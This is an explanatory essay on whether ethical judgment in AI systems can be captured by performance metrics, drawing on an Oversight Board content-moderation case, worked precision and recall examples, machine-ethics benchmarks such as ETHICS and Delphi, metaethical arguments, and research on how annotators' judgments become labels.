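# Whether ethical judgment can be reduced to performance metrics

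## What the question asks and how performance is scored

Ethical judgment means deciding what is good, bad, permitted or owed. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in it when they remove posts from social networks, advise on medical treatment or act on behalf of users. Researchers usually assess these systems with performance metrics, which are rules for turning a system's outputs into a number. Most often the number is the share of answers that match a reference answer, but sometimes it is a grade for finishing a task or for how well a text reads. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such numbers can capture ethical judgment. In content moderation, where a platform decides which posts to keep and which to take down, the dispute is about individual decisions.

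In February 2025 a Facebook user joined an argument about Kenyan politics. Rigathi Gachagua, a former deputy president from the Kikuyu ethnic group, had endorsed Raila Odinga, a Luo, for a post at the African Union. The user mocked another person's reaction to the endorsement and wrote that Gachagua's statement was meant for "tugeges". Meta, which owns Facebook, had added the word to its slur list in January 2024 as an insult to the intelligence of Kikuyu people. Its software found the word and removed the comment, and the user's account received a strike. The user appealed, and a moderator upheld the removal.

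The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, which has binding authority over Meta's content decisions. The Board's questions about the word led Meta to take it off the list and restore the comment in July 2025, five months after the user posted it. On December 9, 2025, the Board ruled in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* that the word should not have counted as a slur at the time. Meta noted on its own page about the case, *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025), that it had already restored the comment.

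The mistake was understandable. Experts told the Board that during the 2022 elections people used "tugeges" for Kikuyu voters who seemed to vote without thinking, and that the word now applies to anyone blindly loyal to a politician. Kenya's social cohesion agency warned in June 2024 that the word "demeans and dehumanizes people", but left it out of its hate speech lexicon. Ethnic insults around Kenyan elections are a serious matter because hate speech helped fuel the violence of 2008, which killed 1,200 people.

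Suppose the comment is one item in a test of Meta's software. Removing it counts as correct if the test is scored against the slur list of February 2025, but as an error if it is scored against the Board's reading. In a test of 10,000 posts, this changes the score by a hundredth of a percentage point. The user told the Board that they had insulted and threatened nobody, that they had made a political comment "in a civil way", and that removing it was unfair. Someone in that position wants to know what was wrong with the sentence, whether anyone read it in context, and who will take the strike off. A Kikuyu reader who felt demeaned by the word would have questions too. The score doesn't reflect these concerns, but it does measure how often the software goes wrong, which no single complaint can show.

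### Counting right and wrong answers

Removing the comment was a value-laden judgment, meaning one that requires taking a stand on what is good, bad, permitted or owed. It involved deciding whether the word "tugeges" demeans people and whether demeaning speech should come down during a campaign, while merely finding the word in a text requires no such stand. These are normative questions, about what ought to be done rather than what is the case.

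To score a system on such questions, researchers attach a label to each item in a dataset, usually by asking people (annotators) for the answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases together with a metric for scoring answers to them. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) defines the term in much the same way and adds that a community's standards determine the metric. A benchmark's ground truth is the set of reference answers it treats as correct. For "tugeges" in early 2025, the ground truth was Meta's list. The manual page for *sklearn.metrics.precision_score*, in the standard software library scikit-learn, describes the reference labels as "Ground truth (correct) target values", though the software cannot check whether they are correct.

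Once the labels are in place, every post falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a violation that the system removed, and a false positive (FP) is an acceptable post that it removed. A false negative (FN) is a violation that it left up, and a true negative (TN) an acceptable post that it left up. Google, in its teaching material for developers, builds the basic metrics from these four counts:

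- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all items on which the system's answer matches the label.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of removed posts that were violations.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of violations that the system removed.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two when they are far apart.

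Three systems moderate the same 10,000 posts, of which 500 break a rule. System N removes nothing. System A wrongly removes 450 posts and misses 50 violations. System B wrongly removes 250 and misses 250.

| | System N | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations removed (TP) | 0 | 450 | 250 |
| Acceptable posts removed (FP) | 0 | 450 | 250 |
| Violations left up (FN) | 500 | 50 | 250 |
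| Acceptable posts left up (TN) | 9,500 | 9,050 | 9,250 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| F1 | see below | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Each system makes 500 errors, so each is 95% accurate. System A removed 900 posts, of which 450 were violations, so its precision is 450/900, or 0.50. It caught 450 of the 500 violations, so its recall is 0.90. Its F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.90 / 1.40, or 0.64. System B removed 500 posts, of which 250 were violations, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50.

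Precision is a share of the removed posts, and System N removed none, so its precision is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. F1 in the form above is then undefined too, though people often set it to zero, and the scikit-learn function has a setting for such cases. N's 95% accuracy comes entirely from the rarity of violations. In Google's more extreme example, where 1% of items are positive, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate "despite being useless".

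The comparison between A and B is less obvious. They have the same precision, since half of the posts each removes are acceptable. A catches 200 more violations than B but also removes 200 more acceptable posts, which leaves accuracy unchanged and gives A a clearly higher F1. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so when two systems make the same total number of errors, the one that catches more violations has the higher F1. The formula leaves out the thousands of acceptable posts that stayed up. Anyone who picks A for its F1 accepts 200 more wrongly removed posts in exchange for 200 more caught violations. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which these counts don't measure.

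All the figures also depend on the labels, so they can change even when the systems don't. Suppose 100 of the violations that System A removed contained a word like "tugeges", and the platform then decides that these posts were acceptable. There are now 400 violations. A has 350 true positives and 550 false positives. Its accuracy falls to 94%, its precision to 0.39 and its F1 to 0.54. System N, which does nothing, rises to 96% accuracy and overtakes A.

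Some wrong removals happen because Meta misapplies its own rules. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta removed for slurs and later restored, including a comment from Ecuador calling a friend "my cholo", a word historically used to insult indigenous and mestizo people. Meta's rules already allowed slurs used in a self-referential or empowering way, and Meta accepted that it had applied them wrongly. Auditors who knew the rules and the languages would have counted these five removals as false positives, but if they took the slur list as given, they would have counted the Kenyan removal as correct. Meta has told the Board about a new system of metrics for enforcement precision, but as of June 2026 it had not shared the data.

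### What a score is a score of

A benchmark is normally a stand-in. People test a system on 10,000 old posts to find out whether it moderates well. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the thing it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four parts: a phenomenon, a task that represents it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon that the score supports. In one well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The claim can fail at any of these steps. For moderation, the phenomenon might be "recognising hateful speech", the task a set of labelled comments, and the metric F1. If the labels come from a list of banned words, a high score supports a claim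 about finding banned words rather than recognising hateful speech.

Bean and 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. When researchers defined the phenomenon they were testing, nearly half of the definitions were contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. So the weakness extends beyond ethics, but ethical terms are especially open to it.

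The standard checks on measures of things that cannot be observed directly, such as personality, come from psychology. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Scores on tests of the same capability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should track scores on tests of something else less closely (discriminant validity). The second check becomes important when people grade written explanations instead of counting matches. Fluency (how smooth, coherent and confident a text sounds, regardless of its content) can then raise a grade meant for moral reasoning, and a grade that tracked only fluency would fail the check.

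A "moral" score could also be measuring more than one thing. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) distinguish predicting how some population would answer a moral question from applying a norm, which means reaching a judgment by a valid argument from the principles of a stated moral theory and the relevant features of the case. A system can do either without the other. For example, a questionnaire might rate a model as caring a lot about harm, but a utilitarian and a Kantian can both care about harm and still reach opposite verdicts. The utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, while the Kantian holds that using a person merely as a means is wrong whatever the total. Kierans and colleagues regard using value questionnaires as evidence of norm application as a common failure of construct validity.

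### Three meanings of "reduced to metrics"

The claim that ethical judgment reduces to performance metrics may mean any of three things. The identity claim is that judging well is the same thing as scoring well. The measurement claim is only that the score reliably tracks good judgment, as a thermometer reading tracks temperature without being temperature. The substitution claim is the practical one that a high enough score is enough to justify handing the decision to the system.

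If the identity claim were true, the measurement claim would follow, but a reliable measure does not establish identity. A person could also accept the measurement claim in full and still reject substitution, on the ground that someone must be there to justify the decision and put it right. Substitution may be sensible even where the measure is crude, if errors do little harm and are easy to undo, as with a spam filter.

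Identity is a claim about what good judgment is, so one clear counterexample could refute it. The Kenyan removal seems to be one, because it was correct according to the label used at the time but was still a bad decision. A defender can reply that the label was wrong and that judging well means scoring well against the right labels. But then someone has to find the right labels. The Board did so by asking how Kenyans use the word, what the rule against slurs is for, and how the removal affected political debate. This was ethical judgment, made before there was a sound label to score against. The reply works only if correct labels exist independently of anyone's deliberation, which is a separate question.

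A single bad case is weak evidence against the measurement claim, because even a good instrument sometimes misreads. A stronger test needs many cases and some check besides the labels. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and language models judge 500 short moral scenarios and, for most of them, choose the grounds of the judgment from a fixed list. Three leading models from 2025 matched the majority human label on 88 to 89% of items. For everyday actions that an annotator judged wrong, the grounds were principles such as harm, honesty or respect, and the overlap between people and models was only 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three models overlapped with each other at 0.69. Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement on labels can be "misleadingly reassuring". That seems right, but the human annotators overlapped with one another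 at only 0.42, so a good part of the gap is ordinary disagreement among people. On this evidence, a label score tracks what most people conclude fairly well but is a poor guide to their reasons. Whether that is good enough depends on whether "good judgment" refers to the conclusions or the reasons.

Evidence about whether software can replace human judgment has to compare the two. The alternative to Meta's software was a moderator, but the moderator who reviewed the Kenyan comment followed the same list and upheld the removal. An outside body that could question the list itself did help, though it took five months. An accuracy figure for the software, however high, doesn't show whether such a review is available or how long it takes.

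Hardly anyone explicitly defends the claim that ethical judgment is identical to performance on a metric. Papers mostly imply it when they report agreement with annotators as moral ability. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, the conclusions of moral judgments without the reasons for them. Three quarters compared the models' judgments with a reference standard.

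Researchers disagree about whether metrics can measure moral judgment and whether they can substitute for it. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think good metrics can capture much of moral judgment, and they blame earlier low scores largely on how researchers ran the tests. When they asked leading models to write the grading criteria for a moral dilemma, the models' lists covered 83 to 89% of what philosophers had put in theirs. Kierans and colleagues criticise present benchmarks but expect that data from experts in several ethical traditions would make it possible to measure how norms are applied. Snoswell and colleagues are more sceptical. They want to use ground truth only for extreme cases and otherwise assess whether a system's verdicts are reasonable, consistent and well justified. Lazar co-wrote both this proposal and the more hopeful paper with Zhu, so the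 two sides overlap.

LaCroix and Luccioni go further and argue that a benchmark for whether a system "is" ethical is impossible. They want researchers to talk about values instead, and to say whose values they mean. The philosopher Joshua May told the UAB Reporter (2026) that current tests do not show moral competence, which would require a model to give appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations. May wants better tests and does not rule out that future systems will pass them. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, object most directly to substitution. They argue that a language model's output can closely resemble a judgment without any evaluation behind it, and that judgment should remain a practice for which people are accountable.

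## Whether there is a correct answer to score against

Measuring a system's accuracy on moral questions requires a set of correct answers. Supplying them is routine work in arithmetic but most of the problem in ethics, because benchmark builders have to take their answers from some source, and a critic can always ask why that source should count as right. So far they have mostly used the verdicts of paid crowd workers, public votes, or expert opinion.

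### Where the answers have come from

The best-known dataset of this kind is ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues presented in 2021. Its scenarios cover justice, duty, virtue, utilitarianism and everyday "commonsense morality", and crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk supplied the judgments. Hendrycks and colleagues kept moral disagreement out by choosing scenarios that few people would argue over and avoiding subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

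This did not guarantee good answers. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained philosophers, relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the three parts named after moral theories. In the utilitarianism part, where the task is to pick the more pleasant of two scenarios, they disagreed with the crowd on 19% of the pairs, so a model that always agreed with them would have scored 81% on that sample. (With only 100 pairs, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from about 12% to 28%.) They also found that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of those on duty lacked the context needed to answer them, while 18% of the prompts on duty required only knowing what is physically impossible. More fundamentally, they object that the questions don't test the theories. Only some utilitarians think pleasure is all that matters, and some utilitarians follow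 rules, so following a rule doesn't show that someone believes in duty for its own sake.

ETHICS also became part of a much larger project, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), which trained a system called Delphi on 1.7 million crowd judgments. Delphi takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict: killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. Asked to sort situations as good, bad or "discretionary" (up to the individual), it matched the crowd's label 80.4% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues merged "good" with "discretionary", the same system's score rose to 93.5%. Always giving the most common label would have scored 40.6% before the merge and 66.1% after it. The headline figure, 92.8%, is the average of two other scores, for which crowd workers judged whether Delphi's written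 answers were plausible.

The Moral Machine was an online game about self-driving cars in unavoidable fatal crashes. Players chose whether to spare passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old, more people or fewer. It had collected nearly 40 million responses by the time its creators published the results in 2018. They meant it to describe what people prefer, but LaCroix (2022) points out in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that three of them also proposed a "voting-based system for ethical decision making" that would use such data to automate decisions. Other researchers have used the responses to check their own models of moral values.

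In some fields, expert opinion is probably a better standard than the opinion of crowd workers. A panel of medical ethicists will notice a missing fact about consent that a crowd worker would miss. But Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, argues that asking the supposedly wise still begs the question, because their judgments are fallible too and nobody has an independent test of who is wise. Prewitt concludes that measurements of this sort will never be worth taking seriously, which is too strong, since people choose judges, teachers and ethics committees without an infallible test of wisdom and sometimes choose well. Prewitt also worries, more convincingly, that if people start taking their moral opinions from AI, their opinions will drift towards its predictions, and its score will go up even if its judgment hasn't improved.

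Earlier datasets that were presented as having the right answers are now mostly of historical interest. *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, by Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, reviews several newer benchmarks that are not presented that way. DailyDilemmas offers 1,360 everyday conflicts with two possible actions each, and records which values a model favours when it picks one. MoralBench scores models against statistics on how people answered the same questionnaire. UniMoral covers six languages and includes questions about the choice, the reasons for it and its consequences. Morables does have an answer key, made up of the morals attached to 709 fables and short stories, which is less open to dispute than most. Even so, strong models sometimes contradicted their own answers when the researchers reframed the choice.

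### Delphi and the average opinion

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that even a perfect Delphi would not be a moral judge. At best, it would reproduce the results of polling the same people at the same time. They compare this with a famous contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check on a scale, and because the guesses that were too high roughly balanced those that were too low. Moral errors need not balance in this way. Talat and colleagues note that most people in parts of Europe hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could reproduce the prejudice.

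Talat and colleagues also object to the form of Delphi's output. A survey makes the descriptive claim that most respondents consider something wrong, whereas Delphi makes the normative claim "it's wrong", with no respondent to argue with. They see ethics as a continuing public argument in which people revise accepted norms, as they did over slavery, so a snapshot of opinion cannot replace it.

Delphi's creators replied at length in Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants, most of them educated and white, and say they don't necessarily endorse those judgments as correct. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in people's judgments about particular cases. They argue that working from cases copes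 better with conflicts between rules, such as when a lie would protect a loved one's feelings, and leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They accept that collecting a crowd's judgments also brings in its prejudices. Rawls later held that ethics must "work from both ends", using common opinions to correct principles of justice and those principles to correct common opinions. The 2025 paper presents Delphi as the first half of that process.

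This reply amounts to conceding that Delphi's score measures how well it predicts people's judgments, not whether those judgments are correct, and that is the point that matters most for a metric. The earlier paper reported that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time". The 2025 version describes the same 92.8% as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match crowd workers' labels, which is the accurate wording. The appeal to Rawls is also weaker than it looks, because his 1951 procedure relied on the considered judgments of people who met a standard of competence, whereas the crowd workers were paid for quick verdicts on single lines of text.

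Talat and colleagues say that moral questions don't have the kind of correct answer that a question about an ox's weight has, but they also say that a majority can be wrong about the Roma. Calling the majority wrong implies that another answer is better, so they need to explain what makes it better.

### The argument that no benchmark can measure ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni turn doubts of this kind into a general argument. It runs roughly as follows:

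1. A benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical only if there is a ground truth about what is ethical.
2. Anyone who builds one therefore assumes that moral facts exist and that people can find out what they are.
3. Philosophers dispute that assumption, and AI researchers have done nothing to earn it.
4. If there are no moral facts, the benchmark measures something else, such as social convention or average preference.
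5. If there are moral facts, the benchmark still fails, because the world keeps producing rare situations that no dataset contains.

So, they conclude, a benchmark for being ethical is impossible either way.

The dispute among philosophers shows at most that benchmark builders are overconfident. The conclusion that benchmarking ethics is impossible depends on both of the last two steps, and the step about rare situations is weak because every benchmark leaves cases out. A driving test doesn't include every road, and 10,000 old posts don't include next year's slang, but each gives a fair estimate of performance on cases like those in the sample. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that the stakes differ, because a chess program that mishandles an unfamiliar position loses a game, while a system that mishandles an unfamiliar moral situation may hurt someone. This is a good reason to distrust a high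 score in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that the score measures nothing.

They also consider an objection to the step about moral facts. Unicorns don't exist, yet one can test whether software tells pictures of unicorns from pictures of zebras, so testing moral judgment shouldn't require real moral facts either. They reply that the pictures are real and people agree about what a unicorn looks like, whereas data on morality could only be data on conventions or preferences. But if agreement makes data on unicorns accurate, the same standard should allow some data on morality, since people agree that gratuitous cruelty is wrong at least as firmly as they agree that unicorns have horns.

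LaCroix's earlier paper makes a narrower case against using dilemmas. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a discussion of abortion. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but not to push a person off a bridge to stop it, though one dies and five live in both cases. Philosophers compare the cases to find out what explains the difference. Their conclusions take the form "if you have these intuitions, then this principle would explain them". LaCroix writes that a dilemma has "no right answer by design", so scoring a car's software against the public's choices treats a tool for probing theories as a source of correct answers.

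This is a persuasive criticism of the Moral Machine, but it overstates how empty dilemmas are. Philosophers use the bridge case as evidence against utilitarianism, and it can only be evidence if pushing the person is wrong, or at least if the intuition that it is wrong carries some weight. LaCroix also considers a reply from people who deny that moral facts exist. They argue that if there are none, surveys are the closest anyone can get to measuring ethical behaviour. LaCroix grants this but calls it beside the point, because researchers usually present their results as being about ethics when they are about opinion.

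### What different views of morality allow

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They accept that a benchmark needs a ground truth and believe there is one. For them a label is fallible evidence that can be improved, like a radiologist's reading as evidence of a tumour. So a realist can reject LaCroix and Luccioni's conclusion by rejecting the step about rare situations. But realism alone doesn't determine which labels are wrong, and a realist who thinks moral facts are very hard to know has as little reason as a sceptic to rely on a crowd's verdicts.

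Relativists think moral claims are true or false by the standards of some community, so they too can accept a ground truth, as long as the benchmark names the community. LaCroix and Luccioni allow that one could benchmark social conventions but deny that this would be ethics. A relativist will answer that ethics consists of such conventions. But averaging members' quick verdicts isn't enough to establish a community's standards, since whole communities can fall short of what they profess. Somebody must also choose the community, which is difficult for a platform whose rule on Kenyan political insults applies both to the people who use them and to the people who feel demeaned by them.

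Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts. LaCroix and Luccioni discuss the oldest version, emotivism, which likens "murder is wrong" to an expression of feeling. On that view, a benchmark could only measure agreement with people's attitudes. Later expressivists, most notably Simon Blackburn, argue that moral claims can still be called true, because saying "it is true that cruelty is wrong" amounts to condemning cruelty. Someone who marks "wrong" as the correct label for an act of cruelty is then taking a moral stand, and can defend it with reasons without assuming the moral facts that realists believe in. This seems to be the most damaging reply to the argument, because it allows for correct answers without realism. However, the score then measures agreement with the moral stand of whoever wrote the answer key, and that person has to defend it.

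The argument is stronger if, as error theory holds, all moral claims are false because nothing has objective value. An error theorist could still test whether a system keeps to useful conventions, but would not call the result a measure of ethics. Whichever view is correct, LaCroix and Luccioni's advice to say whose values a test contains is sound. A realist has as much reason to follow it as a relativist, because readers need to know whose judgment they are trusting.

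### Clear cases

Realists, relativists and expressivists can all agree that torturing an animal for fun is wrong, even though they would explain the claim differently. Evaluators can therefore score a system against a set of such cases without settling any metaethical dispute. Dennis and colleagues think the field has spent too much effort on dilemmas and too little on basic competence of this sort, such as whether a household robot will drop its task to stop a child falling down the stairs. A system that gets these cases wrong has failed by anyone's standard, but success shows much less about its moral judgment, since nearly all the disagreement about moral judgment concerns other cases.

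Picking clear cases by agreement is risky because people once agreed on things that now seem monstrous, such as slavery. Benchmark builders can reduce the risk by asking whether a verdict still stands after they hear from the people it affects, though this takes more work than counting votes.

A less obvious problem is that a description can already contain the verdict. To call cruelty "gratuitous" is to say that nothing justified it. The hard part is often recognizing that an act fits the description. Hardly anyone on the Oversight Board or at Meta would have defended a slur that demeans an ethnic group, but they needed to know whether the comment about "tugeges" was one. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost every study they surveyed picks out the morally relevant features of a scenario before giving it to the model, which they liken to "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model".

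### Judgment without rules

An older objection is that morality cannot be reduced to rules at all. The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that however carefully someone writes rules for what a good person would do, applying them mechanically will sometimes give a result that the writer can see is wrong. On this view, which goes back to Aristotle, a good person recognises what a situation calls for, and general principles hold only for the most part.

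This argument counts against a slur list, but less clearly against a learned model, which doesn't need a list of moral principles. It picks up patterns from examples, which is closer to how McDowell thinks people acquire moral understanding. A trained network could be called a very long rule, since the same input and settings fix what it computes, but it isn't the kind of rule McDowell had in mind, one that a person without moral understanding could read and apply. If being a physical mechanism were enough to rule out judgment, brains would be incapable of it too.

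The second part of McDowell's argument is more threatening. He thought that only someone who shares the concerns behind calling acts good may be able to see what those acts have in common. If so, a learner without those concerns might match every example and still get the next case wrong. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples, so there must be some pattern to learn. Delphi's results modestly support their side. On 259 new situations that its creators wrote to vary the context, it scored 88.7%, against 75.4% for the best result from GPT-3, a general language model of the time. But these were short everyday situations, so the scores provide little evidence of how such a system would do on cases unlike anything its trainers thought of.

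On McDowell's account, ethical questions have correct answers, and a person of good judgment gets them right case by case. His argument therefore allows a benchmark of labelled cases, provided the labels come from people with good judgment. It gives no reason to expect that the average crowd worker's answer is the right one to use.

### A range of reasonable answers

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers show how far research has depended on a single right answer.

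| What the papers did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated verdicts | 68 | 99% |
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 | 96% |
| Compared verdicts with a reference standard | 52 | 75% |
| Asked for justifications | 33 | 48% |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 | 41% |
| Checked whether verdicts were reasonable | 10 | 15% |

The last figure may be too high, since Snoswell and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that testing for an acceptable range of verdicts is "still untouched". Only three papers tested whether a model can detect when it needs more information, although many of the ETHICS prompts could not be answered without it. Fixed cases are also a problem because newer models may have been trained on them and their answers.

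Snoswell and colleagues would reserve ground truth for extreme cases because reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, and reaching a single answer requires a method of combining their views. Different methods give different answers, and the combined view may be inconsistent. Suppose three moderators agree that a comment should be removed if it demeans an ethnic group and such comments should be removed during a campaign. The first thinks both conditions are met and votes to remove the comment. The second finds it demeaning but thinks such comments should stay up during a campaign. The third thinks such comments should be removed but doesn't find this one demeaning. A majority accepts each condition for removal, yet a majority votes to leave the comment up. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no method of combining judgments can always avoid such inconsistencies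 while meeting a few modest conditions, such as counting everyone equally.

Snoswell and colleagues propose that a system be expected to be reasonable, as people in a pluralistic society expect of one another, rather than to match a single answer. A reasonable system gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. Others can then predict it and work with it even where they disagree. Dennis and colleagues likewise want benchmarks to allow a range of acceptable outcomes, possibly with a check on the quality of the explanation.

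Checking only whether answers fall within the acceptable range doesn't do much to distinguish good systems from bad ones. Suppose a system must keep or remove each of 100 posts, of which 40 are clear and 60 are ones reasonable people disagree about. Either answer is acceptable on those 60, so a system that tosses a coin will score about 80%, and only the clear cases will separate it from a good one. The coin-tosser would be inconsistent and have no reasons to give, so scoring on contested posts has to rely mostly on tests of consistency and reasons.

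Somebody also has to set the range by deciding whose disagreement counts, and how many people must hold a view, or how well they must defend it, before it counts as reasonable. Counting heads isn't enough, because in some countries that would admit the majority's view of the Roma. Requiring good reasons takes moral judgment too, though of a more modest kind, because people who can't agree on the best answer can often agree that some answers are indefensible. Those who set the range must also say which community it is for, and revise it when they learn more. In February 2025 an informed person could perhaps have defended either decision about the Kenyan comment, but Meta still had to make one, and a range that includes both wouldn't help it choose. For such choices, Snoswell and colleagues would let the users or community a system acts for steer it within the range. Of the 69 papers, 13 tested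 whether systems could be steered this way.

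## How people's judgments are turned into labels

Dataset builders usually ask several people a question about each post, then merge their answers into a single label, which serves as the ground truth. Changing the question or the merging method can change the label, even if the post and the people stay the same.

### Asking about features or about violations

Suppose a platform bans comments that demean an ethnic group. It can ask annotators whether a comment demeans an ethnic group, without mentioning any rule, and record a violation whenever they say yes. This produces a descriptive label, which is based on whether annotators say certain features are present. Or it can show annotators the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it, which produces a normative label. The two labels should match, because the rule bans exactly what the first question asks about.

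Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a rule about which dogs may live in an apartment building, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which counted as a violation. The forum guidelines, for example, listed threats, obscene language, and negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion. The researchers gathered 2,000 images or comments for each code. For each item, twenty annotators who had not seen the code said which of the three features the item had, and the researchers then applied the code to their answers. Twenty others read the code, said whether the item broke it, and ticked the features that justified their verdict.

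A larger share of the annotators who only described the items gave answers that amounted to a violation. On an average item, the two groups' shares differed by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and dogs. The proportion of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals, and reached 63% among meals whose features annotators had disagreed about.

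The evidence is weakest for comments, the setting closest to content moderation. A test at the usual 5% level can flag up to one item in twenty by chance, so flagging 3.5% of comments doesn't establish that any particular comment got a different label. Even so, the shift across all 2,000 comments was too consistent to be chance.

The gap between descriptive and normative labels remained when the researchers told a third group of annotators what the assessment was for, but not the rule. They tested this because the rule might change labels by giving annotators context. Someone who knows that an outfit is for the office, for example, may have a stricter idea of "high skin exposure" than someone who doesn't. The extra context made no significant difference to the descriptive labels for meals and dogs, but for comments it raised the share of significantly different items from about 4% to 10%.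 Whether annotators gave their verdict before or after listing the features didn't matter either.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could harm someone. Wrongly finding a violation may hurt a person, while misdescribing a photo is only a factual mistake, so annotators may want more evidence before finding a violation. The experiment didn't test this directly, but the explanation fits the finding that annotators who had read the rule also ticked 11 of the 12 features less often. It fits less well with the large gap for school meals, where it is hard to see whom a wrong verdict would hurt. Part of the gap may also come from how ticks are combined, since one tick is enough for a violation. An annotator who wrongly ticks each absent feature 5% of the time has a 14% chance of at least one false tick in three questions.

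The researchers trained models on each kind of label and tested them on normative labels. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. Using normative labels as the standard for accuracy is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce people's verdicts on violations, but someone who thinks annotators are too lenient might prefer the descriptive labels. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to establish the features and then apply the rule, or to reach a verdict and then justify it.

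The gap may not be the same size on real platforms. All the annotators were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States or Canada, and the researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present. A platform's ordinary posts would include many more that clearly break no rule. But the disputed comment about "tugeges" was the kind of item they picked, and Meta's software judged it descriptively, treating the comment as a violation because it contained the word.

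Language models' answers also depend on whether they are asked what is likely to happen or what should happen. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) wrote 697 scenarios about two people with identical records who differed in characteristics such as race, gender or class, and asked six models both questions. They call the first question "descriptive", although the models answer it with a prediction rather than a list of features. In the content moderation scenarios, every model said the two users should be treated alike at least 94% of the time. When asked what was likely in those scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted equal treatment in 19% of them and GPT-5.5 in 99%.

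A benchmark with only the "should" question would therefore have given all six models nearly the same score on moderation. Bhargava and colleagues didn't check whether the models' predictions were true, so it is less clear which model did better on the prediction question. The results also depended on wording. In a simplified version of the test, removing "likely" from the prediction question almost eliminated the difference between one model's answers to the two questions. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that datasets be published with the exact questions put to annotators, and the same advice seems sensible for tests of models.

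### Three votes to two

Most dataset builders turn annotators' answers into labels by majority vote. Suppose five annotators label 100 posts and split three to two on every one. A system that always gives the majority answer scores 100%, although two of the five people disagree with it each time. The score is the same whoever those two people are.

| | The same two people lose every vote | All five lose equally often |
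|---|---|---|
| Match with the majority label | 100% | 100% |
| Match with all 500 individual answers | 60% | 60% |
| Match with each person's answers | 100% for three people, 0% for two | 60% for everyone |

A system that gives one answer per post could match at most 60% of the individual answers here, so the shortfall isn't a fault in the software. But in the first case, the labels always go against the same two people. If they belong to a group that the posts insult, the platform ought to know about their disagreement, which the perfect score hides.

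Real splits among annotators are usually less extreme, but they still make a large difference to scores. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, report that a classifier's score on one task of detecting toxic comments fell from 0.95 with majority labels to 0.73 when researchers also counted the answers of outvoted annotators. A score of 1 means that the classifier ranks every toxic comment above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

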